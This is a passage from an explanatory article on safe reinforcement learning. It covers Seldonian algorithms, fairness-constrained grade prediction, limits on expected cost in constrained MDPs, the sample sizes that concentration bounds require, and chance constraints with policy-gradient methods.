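Even with overlap, the weights can become very large, because w is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and the new policy always chooses the first. The ratio at each step is 1/0.5 = 2 if the old policy chose the first action and 0 if it chose the second. Over 20 steps, an episode in which the old policy always chose the first action has a weight of 2²⁰, or about one million, and every other episode has a weight of 0. Only about one episode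 in a million has the nonzero weight, so there is a 99% chance that a set of 10,000 recorded episodes contains none. The estimated cost of the new policy would then be 0, however harmful the policy is.

Hoeffding's inequality would still hold here, but it would require far more data. If costs are between 0 and 1, the weighted costs have a range of about one million, so a margin of error of 0.05 would require more than 600 trillion episodes. The t bound needs less data but can be too low. If all the sampled weights are 0, the estimated cost and its standard deviation are also 0, which makes the bound 0.

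The problem is much smaller when the two policies are similar. If the new policy chooses the first action 60% of the time instead of always, the ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8, and the largest possible weight over 20 steps is about 38. Importance sampling therefore works best for testing modest changes to an existing policy, or policies that make few decisions per episode.

Thomas and colleagues avoided the product in the insulin study. The only random choice was the daily pair of CF and CR values, so each day's weight was a single ratio. Their algorithm also rejects any candidate that has no matching days in the data. The algorithm in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* offers doubly robust estimation as another option. This method predicts the outcome with a learned model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors, which usually makes the estimate less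 variable if the model is good.

### Predicting students' grades

The largest experiments in the 2019 paper use the grades of the 43,303 Brazilian students from the earlier penalty example. The task was to predict each student's average grade over their first three semesters at university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. Thomas and colleagues set the limit on this gap at 0.05 and δ at 5%. Three versions of their quasi-Seldonian algorithm produced gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, with slightly less accurate predictions overall.

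The algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 trials, but each trial left out one student and trained on all the others, so any two training sets were almost identical. The trials are therefore closer to one success than to 43,303 independent ones, and they provide little evidence about how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data.

In a second experiment, which tested this better, the task was to predict whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues imposed five definitions of fairness, one at a time, each with δ = 5%.

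| Definition | What it compares between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Lower share at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Gap of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of students who reached 3.0 but were predicted not to | Gap of at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of students who fell short of 3.0 but were predicted to reach it | Gap of at most 0.2 |
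| Equalised odds | Both of these error rates | Gaps add up to at most 0.35 |

Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each training set size. In each trial, they trained a classifier on a randomly drawn set of students and used other students to check whether it broke the constraint. The Hoeffding and t versions of their algorithm broke it in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition of fairness and every training set size. Standard classifiers typically broke it at all sizes. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods designed for fairness, both often returned unfair classifiers when the training set was small, even for definitions they were designed to enforce.

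The Seldonian algorithms achieved this partly by returning "No Solution Found" when data were scarce, which does not count as breaking a constraint. They were also less accurate in some cases, but with enough data they consistently returned classifiers about as accurate as the best of the alternatives, which were often unfair.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Fairness Constraints was designed to limit only one of the five kinds of unfairness, and the version of Fairlearn tested supported only two, so some of their failures are unsurprising. The limits, which Thomas and colleagues chose for illustration, are also loose. Among people who would succeed, a classifier could wrongly predict failure for 30% of the women and 10% of the men and still satisfy the limit for equal opportunity. A stricter limit would require more data.

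### The Seldonian Toolkit

Hoag and colleagues built the Seldonian Toolkit so that software engineers could use these methods without programming them from scratch. Users assemble constraints from ready-made blocks in a graphical interface, and a library called the Engine runs the split, selection and safety test. For example, a user can require that the shares of men and women who receive a positive prediction differ by at most 0.2 by typing "abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.2", where PR stands for positive rate. The Engine works with neural networks and other models with a fixed set of parameters, but according to Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, it does not support random forests.

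A second library, Experiments, repeats the procedure on data sets of different sizes. It plots how accurate the models are, how often the algorithm returns one, and how often the returned models break the constraint. Hoag and colleagues demonstrate it on invented house prices, with a constraint that predictions must be similarly accurate in two zip codes. The Seldonian algorithm needed about 1,000 data points to return a model. Its models were less accurate than those from ordinary linear regression, but they never broke the constraint, while the linear regression models always did.

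Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* repeats the grade classification experiment using the toolkit, a newer version of Fairlearn, and a demographic parity limit of 0.2. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm again needed the most data, but was the only method that never broke a constraint. The newer Fairlearn reached nearly the best accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it broke the disparate impact constraint with high probability at most sample sizes.

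The rerun supports the 2019 results only weakly, because it used the same students and only 50 trials per sample size. An algorithm with a true failure probability of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure, so seeing no failures at one sample size does not establish that the probability is below 5%. Hoag and colleagues describe the toolkit as "provably guaranteeing" that models meet their requirements, but according to the tutorial it supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. The guarantee therefore holds only to the extent that the normal approximation is accurate for the user's data.

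## Limits on average harm

The constraint function that researchers use most often is a policy's expected cost minus a limit. It belongs to the **constrained Markov decision process**, which adds two things to the ordinary model: a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a limit, d, on the expected total. The learning problem is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

Here V_c(π) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where c₀ is the cost at the first step, c₁ the cost at the second, and so on. V_r(π) is the same expected value with rewards in place of costs. Both average over everything that can differ between episodes, including the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's responses. The constraint function is g(π) = V_c(π) − d.

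The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. If the harm at each step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), even when an episode has no fixed end. Discounting is harder to justify for harm than for money. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same injury at the start. When episodes have a fixed length, the user can avoid this by setting γ to 1.

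### How a multiplier turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning

Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, which is why Wachi and colleagues think the formulation is so popular. For any number λ, a policy's expected total of r − λc is V_r(π) − λV_c(π). An algorithm that can only maximise reward can therefore handle the constraint, provided it has the right λ. This is the penalty from the insulin example again, except that the algorithm now finds λ instead of the user:

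1. Find the best policy for the reward r − λc.
2. Estimate its expected cost, and add η × (expected cost − d) to λ, where η is a small step size. This raises λ if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, though never below 0.
3. Repeat many times, then return a mixture, which picks one of the policies from these rounds at random at the start of each episode.

Suppose a cautious policy has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, a bold policy has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.3. The bold policy scores higher when λ is below 1, and the cautious one when λ is above 1. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.07 after each bold round and falls by 0.03 after each cautious one. It rises to about 1 and stays near there, with three bold rounds for every seven cautious ones. Ignoring the opening rounds, the mixture uses the bold policy in 30% of episodes. Its expected cost and expected reward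 are both 0.3, which is the highest reward the limit allows.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) stresses that a constrained problem may have no optimal policy that is deterministic. When the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best randomized policy directly. Müller, Alatur and colleagues write in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that practitioners mostly prefer multiplier methods because they are efficient and scale to large problems. Of the 46 entries in Wachi and colleagues' table of representative work on constrained safety, 22 limit expected cost.

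### How much data an average needs

A safety test on expected cost can use Hoeffding's inequality. For costs between 0 and b, setting its margin of error to 0.05 and solving for the number of episodes, n, gives

n = b² × ln(1/δ) / (2 × 0.05²)

With δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n is about 600 × b². Policies A, B and C from the first section all have an average cost of 0.1, but their largest costs are 1, 10 and 100, so n is about 600 episodes for A, 60,000 for B and 6 million for C. At one episode a day, collecting enough episodes for C would take more than 16,000 years.

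The worst distribution that Hoeffding's inequality has to cover is one in which half of all episodes cost 0 and the other half cost b. For b = 100, that distribution has a variance of 2,500, whereas the variance of C is about 10. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance, σ², into account:

margin = √(2σ² × ln(1/δ) / n) + b × ln(1/δ) / 3n

The true variance is unknown, but another version of the inequality uses the sample variance instead. To allow for estimation error, this version replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and multiplies the second term by about seven. The last column of the table assumes that the sample variance equals the true variance.

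| Policy | Largest cost | Variance | Episodes, Hoeffding | Episodes, Bernstein with known variance | Episodes, Bernstein with sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.09 | 600 | 250 | 560 |
| B | 10 | 0.99 | 60,000 | 2,800 | 5,900 |
| C | 100 | 9.99 | 6 million | 28,000 | 59,000 |

The data needed for C falls about a hundredfold, but collecting the remaining 59,000 days from a single patient would still take 160 years. A hospital with 1,000 similar patients could collect them in two months.

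The second term in Bernstein's inequality accounts for rare harm that the sample may have missed. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 days of C include no bad day, in which case the sample variance and the t bound are both 0. The Bernstein bound would still be about 0.86, because its second term depends on the largest possible cost, b, and not on the sample. The user must therefore know b. If costs have no maximum, no number of episodes is enough for a guarantee that covers every distribution, because an event too rare to appear in the data could be costly enough to raise the average by any amount.

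*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses the same kind of bound inside a learning algorithm. For each state and action, the algorithm subtracts a margin from the estimated cost, so that it explores actions whose costs are still uncertain. The margin has the same two terms as Bernstein's inequality, multiplied by constants of about 51 and 60. Theoretical results like this show how much more data is needed as a problem gets harder, but the constants are too large to give a realistic number of episodes.

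### Allowing a small violation or none

Finding the best policy that meets a limit is harder than testing one policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data it takes when the learner has a simulator that can generate a next state for any state and action. They compared two goals. Under **relaxed feasibility**, the policy's reward must be within τ of the best that the limit allows, and its expected cost may exceed the limit by up to τ. Under **strict feasibility**, the reward target is the same but the expected cost may not exceed the limit at all. (Vaswani and colleagues write ε for τ.) If N is the number of state–action pairs, the number of samples is, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

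| Goal | Samples |
|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | N / ((1 − γ)³ × τ²) |
| Strict feasibility | N / ((1 − γ)⁵ × τ² × ζ²) |

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The strict figure also depends on the slack, ζ (the Slater constant), which is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. The strict figure is 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times the relaxed one. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total cost, (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a share of that maximum. If the slack is 10% of the maximum, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as much data, and if it is 1%, about 10,000 times. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems, so the extra data requirement is not a weakness of their method.

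Slack matters because an algorithm has to aim below the limit to allow for errors in its estimates. Suppose the safest policy earns 0, the best permitted policy earns 1, and the algorithm can mix the two. Aiming 0.01 below the limit then loses 10% of the reward if the slack is 0.1, and half if the slack is 0.02. To keep the loss small, the algorithm must aim closer to the limit, which requires more precise estimates, and halving the error takes four times as much data. A limit of zero on expected cost leaves no slack, because costs can't be negative, so the strict bound becomes infinite.

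The additional data mainly helps guarantee a high reward rather than safety. A user who only needs the expected cost to be at most d can solve the relaxed problem with a limit of d − τ, as long as the slack is at least τ. The resulting policy may exceed that lower limit by up to τ, so its expected cost is still at most d. However, its reward is not guaranteed to be close to the best that d allows.

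The same pattern holds without a simulator. Liu and colleagues studied learners that must gather data by running whole episodes of H steps, and found that strict feasibility multiplies the number of episodes needed by (H/ζ)², again the squared ratio of the largest possible cost to the slack. The strict bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which covers systems that run indefinitely and must limit their long-run average cost, also has a factor of 1/ζ².

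### Harm during learning

Relaxed and strict feasibility are both guarantees about the final policy. This is enough if all the learning happens in a simulator, but an algorithm that learns by treating patients can harm them before it finishes. Researchers often measure this by adding up the violations over all K policies that the algorithm runs, π₁ to π_K. They do so in two ways:

- with cancellation: the sum of V_c(π_k) − d
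- without cancellation: the sum of max(0, V_c(π_k) − d)

In the earlier example, 1,000 rounds with λ near 1 include about 300 bold rounds, each 0.7 over the limit, and 700 cautious rounds, each 0.3 under it. The total violation is 0 if the cautious rounds cancel out the bold ones and 210 if they don't. Liu and colleagues use the version with cancellation to measure violations during learning. Müller and colleagues object that an algorithm could score zero on this measure while being unsafe in every other episode. They argue that driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing a car into a wall in the one before. Multiplier methods are prone to this alternation because λ can keep oscillating around its ideal value, as other researchers have observed in practice.

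Müller and colleagues damp the oscillations by adding terms that favour random policies and small multipliers. This gave them the first proof that an efficient method that updates the policy and λ together can make the average violation per episode shrink towards zero without cancellation. However, the proven rate is very slow. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that their bound on the total violation grows in proportion to K^0.93. At that rate, going from 1,000 episodes to a million reduces the average violation by only 38%. If the total grew in proportion to √K, the later paper's target, the reduction would be 97%. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues had already reached the √K rate in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), but with a method that takes much more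 computation.

Even the sum without cancellation depends on what counts as a policy. Suppose the algorithm flips a weighted coin before each episode and acts boldly 30% of the time. Every episode then uses the same random policy, whose expected cost is 0.3, so there are no violations to add up, although the patients receive much the same treatment as before.

### Keeping every policy within the limit

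A stricter definition requires every policy the algorithm runs to have an expected cost of at most d. Few methods guarantee this. Wachi and colleagues' table has 17 entries for methods that limit expected cost and learn by interacting with their environment, and they list only one as guaranteeing safety during training.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, achieve it with a coin flip. They assume that the learner already knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and knows what that cost is. In each episode, their algorithm constructs a new candidate and computes an upper bound, U, on its expected cost. If U is above the limit, the algorithm runs the known safe policy with probability

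(U − d) / (U − cost of the safe policy)

and otherwise runs the candidate. For example, if the limit is 0.3, the safe policy costs 0.1 and U is 0.7, the algorithm uses the safe policy two-thirds of the time. The expected cost is then at most 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, this works in every episode, which Li and colleagues call zero constraint violation.

The guarantee averages over the coin flip, which the algorithm makes before the episode starts. A patient who gets the candidate gets it for the whole episode, and its expected cost could be more than twice the limit. The first candidate chooses its actions uniformly at random. If the largest possible cost is 1, the algorithm would have a 22% chance of running this random policy in the first episode, so an insulin patient could receive random doses for a day under a guarantee of "zero violation".

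Here too, the bound on lost reward depends on the slack, which is now the gap between the limit and the safe policy's cost. One term in the bound is proportional to 1/(slack² × √K), where K is the number of episodes. If the slack is half as large, it takes 16 times as many episodes to bring this term back to the same level. If the learner knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can run that policy until it has a good estimate. If it does not know a safe policy, it has to search for one first and may exceed the limit while doing so. Li and colleagues bound the total violation during this search by a constant that does not depend on the total number of episodes.

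*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems such as robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. The method starts with a rough model of how the system moves, draws many random variations of that model, and runs only policies that would meet a slightly tightened limit under all of them. With enough variations, at least one is probably close to the real system, and the tightened limit allows for the remaining difference. As data arrive, the algorithm adjusts the variations that no longer fit, which allows it to try less conservative policies. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit.

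This guarantee assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that the user knows a bound on how wrong the rough model is, and that at least one policy is safe under every model within that bound. The proof also requires a number of variations that grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the system. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover runs that use fewer. They also prove that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the algorithm could reach through a continuous series of safe changes, though there may be a better policy that it can't reach this way.

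In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, with cost defined as the energy lost in collisions. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit in all three runs. This result is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it because the car used neural networks in place of the models in the proof.

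The probability in such a guarantee may also apply to a single update instead of the whole run. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) calculate how many episodes are enough for an update to turn one safe policy into another with any probability the user chooses. The failure probabilities can add up across updates, as they do across constraints, so a user who wants 95% confidence in a run of 50 updates would need to limit each update's failure probability to 0.1%.

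### What an average cannot distinguish

Because A, B and C have the same average cost, any limit on expected cost either permits all three or forbids all three. More data or a stricter guarantee would not change this. A safety test on a small sample may treat them differently, but not usefully. Suppose the limit is 0.05, so that all three are unsafe, and the test uses the t bound on 1,000 days of data. A and B would almost never pass, but C, the policy with the most severe harm, would pass whenever the sample contained no bad day, which would happen 37% of the time.

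Averages also hide who bears the harm. Suppose 1,000 patients use a dosing policy that causes harm of size 10 to 1% of them each day. The average harm is 0.1 per patient per day, whether it falls on different patients each day or on the same 10 every day. The second case is disastrous for those 10 patients, while the other 990 are unharmed. Averaging a language model's harm over all prompts can likewise hide harm concentrated on a few users.

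A hospital can set a separate limit for each group of patients, but this takes more data. If a group makes up 1% of patients, the hospital needs about 60,000 episodes to get 600 from that group. It must also know which groups to protect. If the 10 people have nothing in common except an unusual metabolism that nobody has measured, the hospital can't write a constraint for them in advance.

### The case for averages

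Despite these problems, expected cost has the practical advantage of being easy to estimate. The sample mean is unbiased, importance sampling can estimate expected cost from another policy's data, and the bounds above hold for any distribution with a known range.

Expected harms also add up. If a hospital runs two systems with expected daily harms of 0.1 and 0.2, the expected total is 0.3, even if their failures tend to happen together, so the hospital can set a total limit on harm and divide it among departments. The average is also a good guide to what a large operator will experience. Over 10 million independent days, policy C would cause about a million units of harm, and the actual total would usually be within 1% or 2% of that. But a single patient using C for a year would most likely experience no harm, and would otherwise experience at least 100 units, so the average of 36.5 units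 a year describes neither outcome. A limit on expected harm is therefore most suitable for frequent harms that someone can absorb or compensate, such as wear on a machine or delays in a delivery network, and much less suitable for injuries.

The third advantage is that algorithms can optimise a policy under such a limit. Any mixture of two policies that meet the limit also meets it, and this property allows linear programming and multiplier methods to find the best policy.

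A defender of averages could also blame the cost scale for the trouble with A, B and C. If a coma is worse than 100 shaky afternoons, the user should give it a cost of 10,000, which would raise C's average to 10 and rule it out. This reply is reasonable when people can agree on how many mild harms equal one severe harm, but raising the largest cost from 100 to 10,000 increases the number of episodes that Hoeffding's inequality requires from 6 million to 60 billion. Users who can't agree on a scale can give every harmful episode a cost of 1, which turns the average into the probability of a harmful episode.

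## Limits on the probability of harm

A **chance constraint** limits the probability that an episode contains a harmful event:

Pr(at least one step of the episode is unsafe) ≤ ε

The constraint function, g(π), is this probability minus ε. Most of the papers in this section write δ for ε. The user has to say which states are unsafe, such as any position inside a forbidden zone, but not how bad each one is. Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. Only 4 of the 46 entries in their table use it, and they say most researchers approximate it because it is so hard to solve directly.

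### Limits per step and per episode

A limit on the probability of harm at each step can allow a much higher probability of harm over a whole episode. Suppose each of an episode's 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are safe is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5%, so 9.5% of episodes contain harm. With 1,000 steps per episode, 63% of episodes contain harm.

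If the steps are not independent, a 0.1% chance of harm at each of 100 steps can mean anything from a 0.1% to a 10% chance of harm per episode. The chance is 0.1% if the same episodes are unsafe at every step, and 10% if no episode has more than one unsafe step. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) therefore define safety over the whole episode, and note that this is stricter than an earlier definition that considered each state separately.

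The length of an episode matters for the same reason. Policy B causes harm on 1% of days but in 26% of 30-day months, so a value of ε means little unless the user specifies the episode length.

### Converting a limit on an average

A limit on expected cost can guarantee a chance constraint. Count the unsafe steps in an episode. The count is at least 1 if the episode is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so it is never smaller than the episode's harm label. Averaging both over all episodes gives

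Pr(count ≥ 1) ≤ expected count

This is Boole's inequality, applied to steps. The right-hand side is an expected cost, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and no discounting. If the user limits this expected cost to ε, the policy satisfies the chance constraint, and every method from the previous section applies. Paternain and colleagues used this conversion to train policies with standard algorithms.

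Converting the chance constraint into a limit on the expected count of unsafe steps makes it stricter than the user intended. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone in 1% of its runs and stays there for 10 steps each time. Its probability of harm is 1%, but its expected count is 0.1. With ε = 1%, the robot satisfies the chance constraint, but its expected count is ten times the limit. To meet that limit without shortening its visits, it would have to enter the zone in only 0.1% of runs. In general, the expected count is the probability of harm multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a harmful run, so the converted constraint becomes stricter as that average rises above one.

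Markov's inequality extends the idea to costs of any size. If an episode's cost, C, is never negative, then x × (1 if C ≥ x, otherwise 0) is never larger than C. Averaging and dividing by x gives

Pr(C ≥ x) ≤ expected cost / x

For policies A, B and C, which all have an expected cost of 0.1, the chance of a cost of at least 1 is therefore at most 10%, the chance of at least 10 is at most 1%, and the chance of at least 100 is at most 0.1%. Each policy reaches one of these bounds exactly, so nobody can tighten the inequality without knowing more about the policy. However, relying on the inequality can rule out policies that already meet the user's requirement. To guarantee that the chance of a cost of 10 or more is at most 0.1%, a user would have to limit the expected cost to 0.01. This would rule out A, although A never has a cost above 1.

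Discounting weakens the guarantee from Boole's inequality, because harm late in an episode adds little to a discounted count. For systems with no fixed end time, Paternain and colleagues show that a limit on the discounted count can still guarantee safety up to a chosen time, but a later time requires a tighter limit.

### Harms that end the episode

For some harms, a designer can avoid the extra strictness altogether. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, consider harms that end the episode, such as a walking robot falling over. They charge a cost of 1 when the robot enters an unsafe state and nothing afterwards. The count is then never more than 1, so the expected count equals the probability of harm. (Their version uses discounting, so it limits a weighted average of the probabilities for different episode lengths.)

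Their algorithm also protects the robot during training. When the learner proposes an action that looks too risky, a backup policy takes over, and the learner treats the episode as if it had ended with a penalty. If the learner gets within τ of the best possible score on this modified problem, the learned policy, running without the backup, has a probability of harm at most τ above the backup's. However, the learner may miss good policies that would often have triggered a takeover.

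If harm does not end the episode, a designer can add a flag to the state that records whether harm has occurred, and count only the first unsafe step. This makes the conversion exact again, but once the robot is in the forbidden zone, the constraint gives it no reason to leave.

### How many episodes a rare harm requires

A user who can run a policy safely, for example in a simulator, can test a chance constraint by counting harmful episodes. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, harm occurs in at most a fraction ε of episodes.

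The simplest test accepts a policy if n episodes pass without harm. If the policy's true harm rate is above ε, the chance of n harmless episodes in a row is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The test has the required confidence if this is at most δ, which means

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

With δ = 5%, the user needs 299 harm-free episodes for ε = 1% and 2,995 for ε = 0.1%. The number needed is about 3/ε. The clinic that tolerated harm on one day in 200 would need 598 harm-free days. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 harm-free episodes for ε = 1%.

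Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of harm-free episodes required only from 299 to 459, whereas reducing ε tenfold requires about ten times as many. A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million episodes at 95% confidence, and no number of episodes can establish that the probability is exactly zero.

This test often rejects safe policies. A policy that causes harm in 0.5% of episodes is well within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without harm. A longer test can allow for some harm by using the **exact binomial bound**. If k of n episodes were harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p for which a policy with harm rate p would have a chance of exactly δ of causing harm in k episodes or fewer:

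Σ (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k

The policy passes if this p is at most ε. With k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which is the simple test. The table shows how many episodes the user needs for the policy to pass, given the number of harmful episodes and δ = 5%.

| Harmful episodes allowed | Episodes needed, ε = 1% | Episodes needed, ε = 0.1% | Chance of passing with a true harm rate of ε/2 |
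|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | about 17,000 | 77% |

The user has to choose a row before the test begins. If the user plans on 299 episodes, sees one harmful episode and extends the test to 473, the policy gets two chances to pass. A policy with a harm rate just above 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

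For the earlier example of 20 harmful episodes in 1,000, the binomial bound is 2.9%, compared with 5.9% from Hoeffding's inequality and 2.7% from the t bound. It is nearly as tight as the t bound and doesn't rely on a normal approximation, so I see little reason to use either of the others when the data are plain harm labels. The binomial bound requires independent episodes from the policy under test, though. Labels reweighted by importance sampling are no longer 0 or 1, so a user with only an old policy's data needs one of the other bounds.

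### Policy gradients for a chance constraint

Finding a policy that satisfies a chance constraint is harder than testing whether a given policy does. Most algorithms for training neural network policies use **policy gradients**. They estimate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters, θ, would affect the objective, then adjust the parameters to improve it.

To find the gradient of the probability of a safe episode, let S be 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise. The probability is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of the trajectory's probability multiplied by S. The gradient of a trajectory's probability is that probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm splits into a sum of terms, and only the terms for the policy's own choices depend on θ. (The environment's unknown transition probabilities drop out, as they do in importance sampling.) The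 result is

∇ Pr(safe episode) = E[S × Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. An algorithm can estimate this by running episodes, without a model of the environment. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, published this formula as, to their knowledge, the first explicit gradient for such a constraint. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that it is a special case of a classical identity, which covers any bounded function of the trajectory.

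The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. An expected cost has a separate term for each step, so an algorithm can judge each action by the costs that followed it. A chance constraint has only S, a single number for the whole episode. The terms ∇ log π_θ average to zero, so subtracting 1 from S leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Safe episodes then contribute zero, so all the information comes from the harmful ones. If harm occurs in 0.1% of episodes, a batch of 1,000 contains one harmful episode on average, and 37% of batches contain none. Even when an episode is harmful, S doesn't identify which action caused the harm. If every episode is harmful, as can happen early in training, S is always 0 and the formula as written produces no update.

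Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the noise by splitting S into two factors at each step. The first records whether the episode has been safe so far, and the second estimates the chance that it will remain safe. An episode that first becomes unsafe at step 80 therefore still provides information about the first 79 steps. In a navigation task, they based the second factor on the distance to the nearest obstacle. They prove that the split reduces the variance of a simplified gradient estimate that omits the ∇ log π_θ terms, but they describe the extension to the full gradient as an intuition.

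Their training algorithm adjusts a multiplier λ, as in the previous section. They prove that the average probability of a safe episode, over all the policies the algorithm produces, eventually reaches at least 1 − ε. The proof assumes that the algorithm nearly solves the reward problem for each value of λ, but in their experiments they updated the policy only once per value. The guarantee also covers only the average, so an individual policy's probability of an unsafe episode can exceed ε.

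*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) proposes a compromise between counting unsafe steps and judging the whole episode. It divides the episode into overlapping windows of a chosen length and checks whether each window is entirely safe. Using one-step windows is equivalent to counting unsafe steps, and using a single window for the whole episode gives the chance constraint. Limiting the expected number of unsafe windows to ε guarantees the chance constraint for any window length.

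Chen and Paternain argue that longer windows bring the problem closer to the original chance constraint but add noise. This isn't always true of the guaranteed version. If the robot spends 10 consecutive steps in the forbidden zone, well away from the start and end of the run, its visit overlaps 19 windows of 10 steps each. The expected number of unsafe windows is then 0.19, while the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, so the window constraint is stricter than the step count it was meant to improve on. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it adjusts λ according to whether the whole episode was safe and uses the windows only as a training signal.

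### Comparison with a limit on unsafe steps

The 2023 paper also proves how much reward a user can gain by using the chance constraint directly instead of the stricter limit on the count. For an episode of T + 1 steps, Chen and colleagues show that

R_count ≤ R_chance ≤ R_count + λ × ε × T / (T + 1)

R_count and R_chance are the highest expected rewards that the two constraints allow. The left-hand inequality holds because, by Boole's inequality, every policy that meets the limit on the count also meets the chance constraint.

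The proof of the other inequality expresses the count of unsafe steps as an average share of the episode's steps, so the strict limit is ε / (T + 1). A policy that keeps whole episodes safe with probability 1 − ε spends, on average, at most a share ε of its steps in unsafe states. It therefore meets a looser version of the limit, with ε in place of ε / (T + 1). Loosening the strict limit raises the reward by at most the limit's multiplier λ times the amount of loosening.

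The theorem shows only that the chance constraint is never worse. The two constraints are identical if, for example, every harm lasts one step. The theorem also assumes that the policy class can represent any policy, and it compares the best policies that exist, which training with a noisy gradient may fail to find.

In the experiments, the chance constraint did do better. Chen and colleagues trained navigation policies with many different penalty weights and found that, at the same share of safe episodes, those trained on the whole-episode probability earned more reward. They also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below a limit in at least 95% of episodes:

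| Training method | Share of safe episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on unsafe steps | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, simple gradient | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, less noisy gradient | 95.3% |

These figures are averages over 10 training runs, each with 200 test episodes. They reflect the algorithms more than the definitions. A policy that met the strict limit on the count would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes, so an algorithm whose policies were safe in only 89% either failed to meet that limit or used a looser one. Results on two standard navigation benchmarks were mixed. With a simulated car, the chance constraint produced more safe episodes than the limit on unsafe steps (99% against 89%) and nearly twice the reward. With a simpler robot, the chance constraint again produced more safe episodes, but the difference in reward was small compared with the variation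 in the results.

### Training a humanoid robot and a drone

Mestres and colleagues, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), applied these ideas to real robots. Their method allows constraints on probabilities as well as expected costs, and aims to keep every policy close to the safe set during training. At each update, it starts from the change that would most improve the reward and finds the nearest change, ξ, that satisfies

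αg + ∇g · ξ + (β/2) × |ξ|² ≤ 0

Here α and β are positive constants. ξ may increase g a little when g is well below 0, but has to reduce it when g is 0 or higher. The last term discourages large changes, for which the gradient is unreliable.

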